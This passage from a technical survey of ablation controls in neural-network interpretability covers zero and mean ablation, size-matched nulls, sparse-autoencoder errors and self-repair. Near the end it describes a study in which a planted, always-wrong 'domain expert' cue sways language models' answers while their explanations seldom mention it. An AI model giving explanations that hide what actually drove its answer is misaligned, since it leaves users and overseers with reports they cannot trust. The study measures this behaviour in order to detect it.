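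This case also shows that "spoofing" can be a misleading name for the excess. Mean ablation does almost no damage here, so the optimal gap must be close to zero, and Li and Janson's definition counts the whole collapse as spoofing. But it seems more natural to say that the model lost a constant it relied on than that the zeros acted as false information. The excess is best understood as damage that a better constant would have avoided.

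### How often zero and mean ablation disagree

The formula for the length of the change suggests that the choice between zero and the mean matters little when *μ* is close to zero, because the two interventions are then nearly the same. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) provides evidence for this from several language models. It ablates the 1 percent of units that respond most strongly to a grammatical rule, and compares the losses of accuracy under zero and mean ablation. The correlation was 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose average activations were close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero. The near-perfect agreement in the five models is therefore weak evidence that their results would hold under a substantially different replacement. Mean ablation lowered accuracy by 7.88 percent on average for the selected units and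 5.82 percent for random units, so most of the damage did not depend on which units were chosen.

Large effects concentrated in a few components can remain large whether those components are replaced with zeros or with means. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for grade-school mathematics. Mathematics accuracy fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, while performance on general tasks fell by 1.0 point in both cases.

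Rankings of single heads are less stable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when other heads fail. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the replacement. The paper's own method, which measures how a head's effect changes once other heads are removed, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across zero, mean, resampled and random replacements. The design of the experiment mattered more than the replacement because a backup head does little while the main heads still work, so no replacement value can reveal it in an intact network.

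Some researchers choose zero ablation because it gives clearer results. In a pilot test for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation of either five supposed reasoning heads or five comparison heads reduced a model's score on competition mathematics from about 60 to about 50. The paper therefore uses zero ablation, and interprets its results only as evidence of what happens when a group of heads is completely off. This restriction is sensible because a method that separates the two groups isn't necessarily more accurate. The groups may differ mainly in how much damage zeros do. The averages may also have been poor replacements, because the mathematics problems vary so much.

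Where the zeros are applied can matter even more than the choice of replacement value. An attention block computes its heads separately, then mixes their outputs with a matrix called the output projection. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that a natural way to program the ablation zeroes part of the block's output after this mixing, which removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. On a copying task, the effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated with those from zeroing heads before the mixing (*r* = 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

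### Removing parts of an input

When deleting pixels changes a prediction, the unnatural holes may likewise be the cause. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) give examples in which they deleted, blurred or averaged randomly chosen pixels. The objects remained easy to recognise, but the classifiers' predictions changed, sometimes to unrelated classes.

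Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by making the altered images familiar. Their test, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), evaluates an attribution method as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by the scores that the method assigns.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels, such as 30 or 90 percent, with the average colour.
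3. Train new classifiers from scratch on the altered training images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall suggests a better ranking.

When 90 percent of the pixels were removed at random as a baseline, a classifier trained on normal ImageNet photographs fell from 76.68 percent accuracy to 0.5 percent, whereas classifiers retrained on such images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the drop therefore did not come from a loss of information about the class. Unfamiliar images may not explain all of it either, since a retrained classifier can also learn to make better use of the remaining pixels.

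Three common attribution methods (plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) were no better than random rankings at finding the informative pixels. Two methods that combine 15 noisy estimates by squaring them or taking their variance did much better, but simply averaging the estimates did not help.

Retraining can keep a bad feature ranking from looking good. Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while only uninformative features were being replaced, as it would under a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the first informative feature was replaced.

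An obvious objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model, not the one being explained. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, and an attribution method correctly highlights the water. After the experimenter removes the water and retrains, the new classifier may learn to recognise hulls. Accuracy then barely falls, and a correct explanation fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model has changed, but argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. However, a fall shows only that the pixels held information that the rest of the image could not replace, and the original model may have ignored it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the scores partly reflect the structure of the data, whatever the quality of the model or the explanation, and advises against ranking methods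 by these scores alone. ROAR is therefore better for measuring where a dataset holds information about the class than for measuring what a particular network uses.

Li and Janson discuss a similar remedy for internal components, which is to train the network with dropout. Dropout randomly zeroes components during training, so the network learns to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. Zero ablation then measures the effect of deleting a component more accurately, but dropout also tends to make the network spread each computation over many components, so each one matters less.

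### Generated replacements

Another approach keeps the original model and replaces the removed part with realistic content. Cohen and colleagues use an image generator to repaint the 10 to 50 percent of an image that an attribution map ranks highest. They ask the generator for the classifier's second choice, and count a success only if the prediction changes to that class. A success gets more weight if the new prediction depends on the repainted area or on areas that already supported that class. For convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first in the usual tests, but GradCAM or FullGrad did better with repainting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that unnatural pixels had raised the scores of SmoothGrad's scattered maps by disrupting the classifier.

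However, repainting is a deliberate form of spoofing. It supplies evidence for another class, so it tests whether new content in a region can change the decision rather than how much the classifier loses without the old content. The test also works only for classes that the generator can draw. When the repainted region covers more than 50 percent of the image, the generator often succeeds just by adding a second object.

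Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, note that crude replacements make irrelevant pixels look important, whereas a generator designed to restore the missing area can make relevant pixels look unimportant. If the generator reconstructs the missing part of a handwritten 8 from the rest, for example, the prediction doesn't change. They propose filling gaps with knockoffs, artificial variables that have the same statistical relations to one another as the originals do, but resemble the originals as little as possible and add no information about the outcome. They tested knockoffs only on small images of handwritten digits.

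Inside a network, realistic replacements are even harder to find. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value can usually be computed almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. A generator that used those neurons would therefore put back nearly the original value and remove almost nothing. Almost any other value creates a combination of activations that the network would practically never produce by itself, although this does harm only if later layers respond to the mismatch.

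## Comparing an ablation with a perturbation of the same size at the same place

Every replacement value disturbs the network in its own way, so a better one reduces the ambiguity between importance and fragility but doesn't remove it. An experimenter can instead keep the ablation and measure how much damage an unrelated change of the same size does at the same place. Kousar and Zia's shuffled changes are an example of such a size-matched null.

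### How to build a size-matched null

A block's output at each image patch is a list of numbers, one per channel. Kousar and Zia proceed as follows:

1. For each image, compute Δ = *x̄* − *x*, the change that mean ablation makes to the block's output *x*.
2. Draw a random reordering Π of the channels and apply it to Δ. Use the same reordering for every image and patch.
3. Leave the block switched on and add ΠΔ where Δ would have entered.
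4. Repeat with ten reorderings and average the results.
5. Subtract to get the content effect, *C* = accuracy under the null − accuracy under the real ablation.

For example, if Δ is (3, −1, 0, 2), shuffling it might give (0, 2, 3, −1), which has the same length, √14. A positive *C* means the real ablation did more damage than the shuffled changes.

A second null keeps every number in its own channel and flips signs at random, which might give (3, 1, 0, −2). The result is identical to the real change in about half of the channels, so Kousar and Zia use sign flips only to check the shuffled null. The nulls are quick to run, since one pass of the smallest MambaVision model over all 50,000 images takes about two minutes.

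### Results for MambaVision

Kousar and Zia tested three sizes of MambaVision (T, S and B) and two image classifiers without Mamba blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. Swin-T lowers the resolution in stages, as MambaVision does, while DeiT-Small processes the image at one resolution.

At L2B4 in MambaVision-T, the real ablation caused a drop of 1.13 points. The ten shuffled changes caused an average drop of 1.29 points, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the sign flips caused a drop of 1.35. The content effect is therefore −0.16 points relative to the shuffled changes or −0.21 relative to the sign flips, and neither differs reliably from zero after correction for testing 12 blocks.

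Ablating L2B4 did more damage than ablating any other block because it makes a large change at a fragile place. The change is 0.30 times as long as the residual stream, the largest ratio for any block. Across the six attention positions, damage from the shuffled changes rose almost exactly in proportion to their relative size. Attention positions are more fragile than Mamba positions, but they always come later within a stage, so the experiment can't show whether block type or depth is responsible.

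L2B4 may still compute something useful. A shuffled change can interfere with everything that earlier blocks wrote to the stream, whereas the ablation removes only what L2B4 would have added. Equal damage means that losing L2B4's contribution is no worse than this general interference.

Averaged over all 12 blocks of MambaVision-T, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Before the main runs, Kousar and Zia decided to treat anything within 0.10 points of zero as practically no difference. They later justified this margin by the variation between shuffles, since the damage measured for a single block differed by 0.10 to 0.24 points between its mildest and harshest shuffles. The margin is still wide for a model in which the average damage per block is only 0.34 points.

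An average near zero could also conceal large effects of opposite sign. In Swin-T, eight of the 12 blocks had a reliable content effect, but the average was only +0.07. The results for single blocks are more informative:

| Model | Average loss per block (points) | Blocks where the real ablation was reliably worse | Blocks where the null was reliably worse | Largest content effect, either sign (points) | Content share *R*, accuracy | Content share *R*, rank |
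|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 1 of 12 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 1 of 15 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 6 of 12 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 5 of 12 | 2 | 8.75 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

DeiT-Small and Swin-T serve as positive controls. In DeiT-Small's second layer, the real ablation caused a drop of 9.7 points and the shuffled changes caused a drop of 5.4, so the test can detect a content effect. In all three MambaVision models, the only block with a reliably positive content effect is an attention block in the last stage.

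However, a block that costs 0.1 points has little room for a content effect of a full point. Kousar and Zia therefore also divide the typical content effect by the typical damage to get the content share:

*R* = √( Σ max(*C*ᵦ² − *v*ᵦ, 0) / Σ *d*ᵦ² ).

Here *d*ᵦ is the loss from ablating block *b*, and *v*ᵦ is the average amount sampling noise adds to *C*ᵦ². On this scale, MambaVision-T is level with Swin-T in accuracy. Its content effects are therefore small at least partly because the network loses little when any one block is ablated. For MambaVision-B, *R* is indistinguishable from noise.

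*R* also has a weakness. Squaring removes the sign of *C*, so the sum includes blocks for which the null did more damage than the real ablation. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the shuffled changes caused a drop of 10.1. This layer accounts for about three quarters of the model's squared content effects, and without it *R* would be about 0.46 instead of 0.91. In Swin-T, more than half of the sum comes from the two blocks where the null reliably did more damage. A high *R* therefore shows that real and shuffled changes do different amounts of damage, but not that the network depends on what its blocks computed.

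The near-equality in MambaVision-T also depends on the images. When Kousar and Zia added random noise to 10,000 of the photographs, ablating the Mamba block L2B0 caused a loss 4.1 points larger than its null did, while ablating L2B4 caused a loss 4.0 points smaller than its null.

#### Why the measures disagreed

Block L3B3 seemed to carry content when judged by accuracy but not by log-probability. Across the blocks of MambaVision-T, the two measures were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.06). Kousar and Zia attribute the disagreement to confidence. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes a classifier's confidence but not the order of the classes, so it affects the log-probability of the true class but not its rank.

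Measured by rank, ablating L2B4 did almost the same damage as either null (0.0238, against 0.0235 for shuffling and 0.0229 for sign flips, on a logarithmic scale). Most of the differences in log-probability therefore come from changes in the model's confidence. MambaVision is prone to such changes because it was trained on softened labels. Its average confidence is 61 percent, although it is right 82 percent of the time, so an ablation that increases its confidence can raise the probability of the right class while accuracy falls.

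#### Why one shuffle is not enough

With a single reordering, three blocks of MambaVision-B appeared to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points. With ten reorderings, the estimates shrank to between 0.00 and 0.09, and none was reliable. The worst case was the first block of Swin-T, whose estimate fell from 1.65 points to 0.32. Damage to that block varied between reorderings with a standard deviation of 1.32 points, so a single reordering could give a very misleading estimate. Averages over a whole model changed much less.

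### What equal size leaves unmatched

A size-matched null changes the same place by the same amount as the ablation, but in an arbitrary direction. In the first-order formula, ‖*g*‖ and ‖Δ‖ are the same for both, and only the cosine can differ. The control is meant to isolate the effect of direction, but direction can matter for reasons unrelated to a component's content. Later layers may respond strongly to any change along directions in which real activations usually vary. If the real ablation moves the state along such a direction and the shuffled change doesn't, the difference between their effects will look like an effect of the component's content.

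The opposite error occurs when shuffling is unusually destructive because it puts large values into channels that normally hold small ones. This may be why shuffling did so much damage in DeiT-Small's first layer. Sign flips avoid this problem, and in MambaVision-T they gave nearly the same average content effect as shuffling (−0.005 points). The two nulls differed mainly where the ablation's change was concentrated in a few channels, and shuffling did more damage in four of five such blocks.

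Kousar and Zia also tried resampling, which ranked the blocks of MambaVision-T in almost the same order as mean ablation (rank correlation 0.96). It did reliably more damage than mean ablation at seven blocks and reliably less at none. Unfamiliar block outputs therefore can't explain the whole pattern. But resampling makes a larger change than mean ablation and brings in another image's content, so it can only confirm which positions are fragile, not that real and unrelated changes of equal size do equal damage.

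#### The errors of sparse autoencoders

An earlier dispute about language models shows how much the choice of random direction can matter. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation *x* as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that the model uses these same features. The rewritten activation never exactly equals *x*, and Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, asked whether the error is harmless. Gurnee replaced *x* with either the autoencoder's version or a random point just as far from *x*, and measured the KL divergence from GPT-2 small's normal predictions on 2 million tokens.

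In the residual stream, the autoencoder's version changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. The ratio stayed above two when Gurnee changed only one token, so the difference can't be fully explained by any relation between the autoencoder's errors at different tokens, which could make them accumulate over a text, unlike random errors. For autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Comparisons with 500 random points for individual tokens showed that many of the autoencoder's errors changed the predictions about as much as random ones did, while some changed them much more.

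The result seemed to show that autoencoders lose something the model needs. Commenters on the post objected that real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a random direction mostly points where the model ignores changes. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this objection with two better baselines. One used the difference between two real activations from other texts, and the other used the difference between two artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones. At equal length, random changes from either baseline generally did about as much damage as the autoencoder's errors, though the comparison varied considerably between layers. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) summarizes this line of work more strongly, stating that the effect disappears.

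Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier baseline, which pushed the current activation *x* towards another activation *x*′. The direction *x*′ − *x* subtracts part of the current activation, and it changed the output more than directions that did not. Ablation also subtracts the current activation, since Δ = *x̄* − *x*. But in ablation this removal is what is being studied, so a null should leave it out.

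Matching averages and correlations still doesn't produce a realistic activation. GPT-2's output hardly changes when a real activation is pushed a short distance, but changes quickly as the push gets longer. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from autoencoder features and found no such plateau around them. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) ablates a set of autoencoder features and avoids artificial directions in its control by removing other features active on the same input. It selects these in random order until the vector they remove is nearly as long as the one removed by the ablation.

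#### When the control is far harsher than the real change

Random changes can also do much more damage than changes from training of the same relative size. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) studied the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after further training had adapted it to handle images. The adapted model scored 9.6 points lower than the original on a test of following written instructions. The control instead added random noise to the original model's weights, scaled to match the relative size of the training change in each part of the network. The score fell 61.4 points, from 72.1 to 10.7.

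Training had changed the weights in directions that left most abilities intact, which random noise is very unlikely to do. Subtracting the loss caused by noise from the loss caused by the adaptation would give a "content effect" of about −52 points, even though the adaptation clearly affected the model. When a null does much more damage than the real change, the comparison can't show that the real change was unimportant. The study changed weights instead of activations, but the same caution applies to DeiT-Small's first layer.

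### Removing whole groups of blocks

A size-matched null guards against overrating a component at a fragile place. Researchers can also underrate a component because other components make up for its loss. Ablating it then does little damage, and the null may also do little, in which case the content effect is close to zero too.

Kousar and Zia tested for this by removing all blocks of one type together. When the six attention blocks of MambaVision-T were ablated one at a time, the losses summed to 2.96 points, but ablating all six together caused a loss of 20.58 points. For the six Mamba blocks, the joint loss was 3.90 points, 3.7 times the sum of the single losses.

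Large disturbances can compound regardless of their content, so the groups of blocks also need nulls. If each block gets its own reordering, the shuffled changes point in unrelated directions and partly cancel in the residual stream, whereas the real changes may point in similar directions and add up. Kousar and Zia therefore built a second, aligned null that uses the same reordering for every block in a stage, which preserves the angles between the blocks' changes.

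| Blocks removed from MambaVision-T | Real ablation | Separate reorderings | Aligned null | Real minus aligned null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six attention blocks | 20.58 | 4.22 | 7.81 | 12.77 |
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 | 2.10 |

Alignment explains some of the extra damage, but not most of it. The other two models gave similar results, with differences of 5.5 and 8.0 points for their attention blocks. MambaVision therefore depends heavily on what its attention blocks compute, although single ablations barely showed this.

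Removing two blocks at a time was less informative. In MambaVision-T, removing both blocks did reliably more damage than the two separate removals combined for nine of the 66 pairs. All nine paired blocks of the same type, and seven were direct neighbours. But when Kousar and Zia ran aligned nulls for the four strongest pairs, only removing L2B4 with L2B5 did reliably more damage than its null, by 0.84 points. For the other three, any two aligned changes of that size would have compounded almost as much.

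Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found an even larger gap in transformers trained to reverse or sort sequences. Removing certain early-layer components one at a time did little damage, but removing them together did 14 times as much damage as the individual results predicted. Gradient-based attribution had ranked these components highly, which Ye counts as an error. The joint result suggests that the high rankings were partly correct for the group, even if no single component was essential.

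Other researchers compare ablating a group of components with ablating random groups of the same number. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports that the five heads with the largest effects on one half of the data also had much larger effects on the other half than 1,000 draws of random heads or of heads from the same layers. Testing the heads on data that wasn't used to select them keeps the noise that influenced the selection from also inflating the measured effect. This control uses only real ablations, but it doesn't match the size of the perturbations.

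Matching only the number of layers removed can be misleading if some positions are much more fragile than others. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing random layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B produced an average perplexity about 66 times as high as removing the same number of attention layers did. Perplexity varied widely across the five random draws because some included critical early layers. The comparison therefore partly reflects where the attention layers are.

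#### A checklist for ablation studies

Kousar and Zia condensed their procedure into eight steps:

1. Build the reference average from the kind of images under test. At 384 pixels, reusing averages from 224-pixel images hid an average content effect of 0.23 points.
2. Ablate the block and compare the result with the unmodified network on the same images.
3. Run a size-matched null with several draws, and a second kind of null as a check.
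4. Compare damage with the size of the change to find fragile positions.
5. Average the content effects over blocks, judge them against a margin fixed in advance, and relate them to the damage.
6. Report accuracy, log-probability and the rank of the true class.
7. Ablate groups and neighbouring pairs, with aligned nulls.
8. To test a mechanism that many blocks share, freeze it in all of them at once and try the method on a positive control.

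The last step concerns selection, the ability of Mamba blocks to adjust how they pass information along depending on the input. Freezing it in one block of MambaVision-T lowered performance by at most 0.23 points. Removing its dependence on the image in all six blocks lowered performance by 0.79 points, a fifth of the Mamba blocks' combined contribution. As a positive control, Kousar and Zia froze selection in a Mamba language model that could copy repeated sequences, and its copying accuracy fell from 19 percent to zero.

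### Self-repair in language models

A joint ablation can reduce performance more than the separate ablations combined for two reasons. Several components may already do the same job, so that removing one leaves enough others to do it. Or the remaining components may change what they do after the ablation, which researchers call self-repair. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) gave an early example from GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. A few "name mover" heads normally write the right name to the output. When the experimenters switched these off, other heads that don't normally do this took over.

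Contributions to the logits are nearly additive, so researchers can calculate a component's direct effect, which is the amount the component itself adds to a token's logit. If nothing else reacted, ablating the component would lower the logit by that amount.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared each layer's direct effect on the answer with the effect of ablating that layer, in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that was recalling facts. Each ablation replaced one layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the answer's score by less than the direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after attention layer 18 was ablated. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. The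 model had never trained with dropout, so it did not learn to compensate by training with parts removed.

#### Measuring the repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair, the part of the loss that the rest of the model makes up for. Researchers measured self-repair for each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens and repeated the test in other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens it more than made up for the loss, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

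Part of the repair comes from simple rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the stream by a factor *S* proportional to its length. A head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes it longer, so removing the head gives a smaller factor *S′* and amplifies everything that remains:

change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S′*) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 15, the loss in direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio *S*/*S′* is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss without any response from later components. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though this figure is only a rough guide.

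Rescaling also creates a problem for size-matched nulls. The squared length of the stream after a change is

‖*h* + Δ‖² = ‖*h*‖² + 2*h* · Δ + ‖Δ‖².

Removing a component that points partly in the same direction as the stream makes the middle term negative and can shorten the stream. A shuffled change is usually almost perpendicular to the stream, so the middle term is close to zero and the stream becomes slightly longer. Rescaling then reduces the damage from the real ablation but not from the null, even though their sizes match, so the measured content effect may be too low. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the scaling factor at its original value during an ablation, and doing the same for the null would make the comparison fairer.

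#### Backup heads

Rescaling does not explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the three main name movers and found that the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing both sets did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined.

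To test whether the backups would react to any comparable disturbance, the experimenters searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the paper's method, which looks for heads that matter more after a removal, found the backups with an AUC of 0.40, which is worse than chance. The AUC was about 0.94 when they removed the true name movers, so the backups responded to the loss of the name movers in particular. This control matches interventions by their effect instead of by vector length, which helps when studying what a removal sets off rather than how much damage it does.

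The method works less well outside this circuit. Its results agreed with separate measurements of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, heads chosen by the method did more to complete a known circuit than random heads did. They also did more than the model's next-best heads of the same kind, a stronger control, in five of the eight.

#### Repair that was there all along

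A backup that increases its contribution after an ablation may simply have stopped subtracting from the logit, rather than switched on. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds *x* to a logit, and a later one reacts by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair through anti-erasure, and that these neurons differ between prompts.

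Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general consists of such standing opposition. They asked four language models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal gradually. If a neuron's activation is *a* on one statement and *a′* on its twin, they set it to

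*a*(*λ*) = (*a* + *a′*)/2 + *λ*(*a* − *a′*)/2.

The neuron has its normal value at *λ* = 1, no longer distinguishes the two statements at *λ* = 0, and has the value for the opposite verdict at *λ* = −1.

They then measured the contribution *E* of 81 later components at each setting. If a component switches on only after a loss, its contribution should stay level at first and then rise. For 68 of the 81, the contribution instead followed a sloping straight line, *E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the values at *λ* = ½ and −½, with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. In 52 cases the slope was negative, so the component contributed more as the core signal weakened. These components were already responding to the core neurons in the intact model, and the ablation only reduced the signal they responded to.

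The scale also shows how arbitrary an ordinary ablation can be. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false twin, setting it to zero corresponds to *λ* = −4 on the true statement, a strong signal for the wrong verdict. On the false statement it corresponds to *λ* = +4, which exaggerates the signal for the right verdict, so neither case measures the loss of information.

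The evidence for a single explanation of self-repair is still narrow. Ahmad and colleagues studied one type of question, read the answer from a single token and chose components whose weights link them to words about truth, so the proportion of opposing components may differ elsewhere. The straight line holds only between −1 and 1. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the indirect-object task followed the line, all with negative slopes. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the repair they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But an ordinary ablation tends to shorten the stream, while exchanging one natural activation for another need not, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

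If opposition is always present, a single ablation correctly measures the net drop in the network's performance but understates the component's direct effect on the answer. An experimenter can estimate that effect by holding the later components at their original outputs. Testing whether the network needs the component's function at all requires removing the component together with its backups. Rushing and Nanda think that partial repair rarely hides the most important parts of a circuit, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest. Moderately important heads are more likely to be misclassified by a cut-off, especially on narrow tasks where repair can be complete.

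## Controls for directions and features inside the network

Many interpretability claims concern a single direction in the residual stream, which is smaller than a block. The direction might be a steering vector, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations), or a feature that a sparse autoencoder learns. The usual control is a random direction of the same length at the same place, similar to the channel-shuffled changes that Kousar and Zia used for whole blocks. This control is often too easy to beat when testing a single direction.

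Critics of Gurnee's autoencoder test pointed out that a random direction mostly points where real activations hardly vary. Erasing a random direction also removes very little of the state. Researchers extract the directions they test from real activations, which also reflect the topic, the format of the prompt and much else. A direction fitted to any of these could outperform a random one without being related to the property under test.

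### What each control holds fixed

An experimenter can match more than length:

| Control direction | What it shares with the real one | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal norm | Length and point of entry | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Covariance-matched | Length, and a tendency to lie where activations vary | Any push along common directions of variation has the effect |
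| Label-scrambled | Length, examples and fitting procedure | The procedure gives an equally effective direction whatever the labels |
| KL-matched | Amount of disruption to unrelated outputs | Any equally disruptive push has the effect |

A covariance-matched direction is a random vector with the variances and correlations of real activations, rescaled to the right length. Lee and Heimersheim use this kind of direction as one of their baselines. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along each of 99 others. The variance averages about 2 along a uniformly random direction and about 35 along a covariance-matched one, so erasing a covariance-matched direction usually changes the state far more.

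A label-scrambled direction comes from the same examples as the real one. A steering vector is often the average of the differences *d*ᵢ between activations on paired examples, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. Scrambling flips the sign of each difference at random before averaging:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ *d*ᵢ and *v*_scrambled = (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where each *s*ᵢ is +1 or −1.

The flips rarely cancel exactly, so part of the real direction survives. If the individual differences typically deviate from their average by the length of that average, half of all scrambled directions have an absolute cosine above about 0.56 with the real one. Using more examples doesn't reduce this overlap, because the surviving part and the noise shrink at the same rate and rescaling restores both. Scrambling is therefore a strict control, and it becomes stricter the better the pairs agree. If every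 pair gave the same difference, each scrambled direction would be either the real one or its opposite.

For a KL-matched control, the experimenter scales a random vector until it changes the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does, as measured by KL divergence. Two vectors of equal length may disrupt a model to very different degrees, and this control removes that difference.

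### A planted cue

Eftekharizadeh's study, introduced earlier, used covariance-matched and label-scrambled directions as controls when testing whether a model's explanation draws on a cue that swayed its answer. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with the cue "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", in which X was always wrong. In three models, the cue raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points over the same questions without it. When asked why they had chosen X, the models mentioned the cue in at most 6.4 percent of explanations.

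A model can use information without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh intervened inside the networks. Every question had a twin whose cue named a different wrong option, X′, while the answer to be explained stayed X. With these pairs, Eftekharizadeh could collect three kinds of evidence and compare each with a control that removed the identity of the cued option.

The component analysis tested whether a small set of components carried most of the cue's effect. In a preliminary test of how another kind of cue affected the answer, 24 of 476 components recovered 91 percent of the effect. This was 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers recovered, so the method can detect a concentrated effect. For the effect on the explanation, the ratio was 2.42 on one set of questions but only 1.85 on another, below the required 2.

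The patching evidence came from copying activations from the pass that produced the answer into the pass that explains it. A copy may have a generic effect, which doesn't depend on the cue in the run that supplied the activations, and an identity-specific effect, which does. Comparing copies from two runs with different cues separates these effects. The total effects of the two copies were almost equal, so nearly all of the effect was generic. In a test that replaced the cue with neutral text of equal length, the estimated identity-specific effect was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

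The equal length was essential. An earlier version of the test deleted the cue, which shifted all later tokens, and the misalignment produced an effect as large as the one expected from real use of the cue. A sham cue naming an option that didn't exist also produced an effect ten times as large as the real cue's. Without this split, a single patching effect would have been easy to mistake for evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

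#### A direction for the cued option

The remaining evidence came from a direction that represents the cue. Eftekharizadeh modelled the state on question *i* with cue *c* as

*h*ᵢ_c = *α*ᵢ + *β*_c + *ε*ᵢ_c,

where *α*ᵢ belongs to the question, *β*_c to the cued option, and *ε*ᵢ_c is the remainder. Subtracting the states of two twins removes *α*ᵢ. The fitted option effects explained 94 to 97 percent of the variation in these differences on new questions. For each pair of options, the direction is *β*_X′ − *β*_X, rescaled to length one.

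The experimenter then either erased the state's component along this direction or replaced it with its value under the other cue. The experimenter made the edit at the last token of the original question prompt and measured its effect at the last token before the explanation. An effect of 1 means the edit moved the prediction as far as actually changing the cue would.

Eftekharizadeh set three criteria for success before looking at the test data. The real direction's effect had to differ reliably from zero. The control had to reproduce less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of a 95 percent interval, and the control's effect had to lie within 0.10 of zero.

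| Model | Variation explained | Effect of erasing | Effect of exchanging | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.938 | 0.0000 | −0.0002 | No reliable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.972 | −0.00001 | 0.00012 | Reliable but negligible when exchanging; fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.955 | 0.0028 | 0.0000 | Scrambled labels reproduce most of the effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.941 | −0.0006 | 0.00047 | Passes when exchanging |

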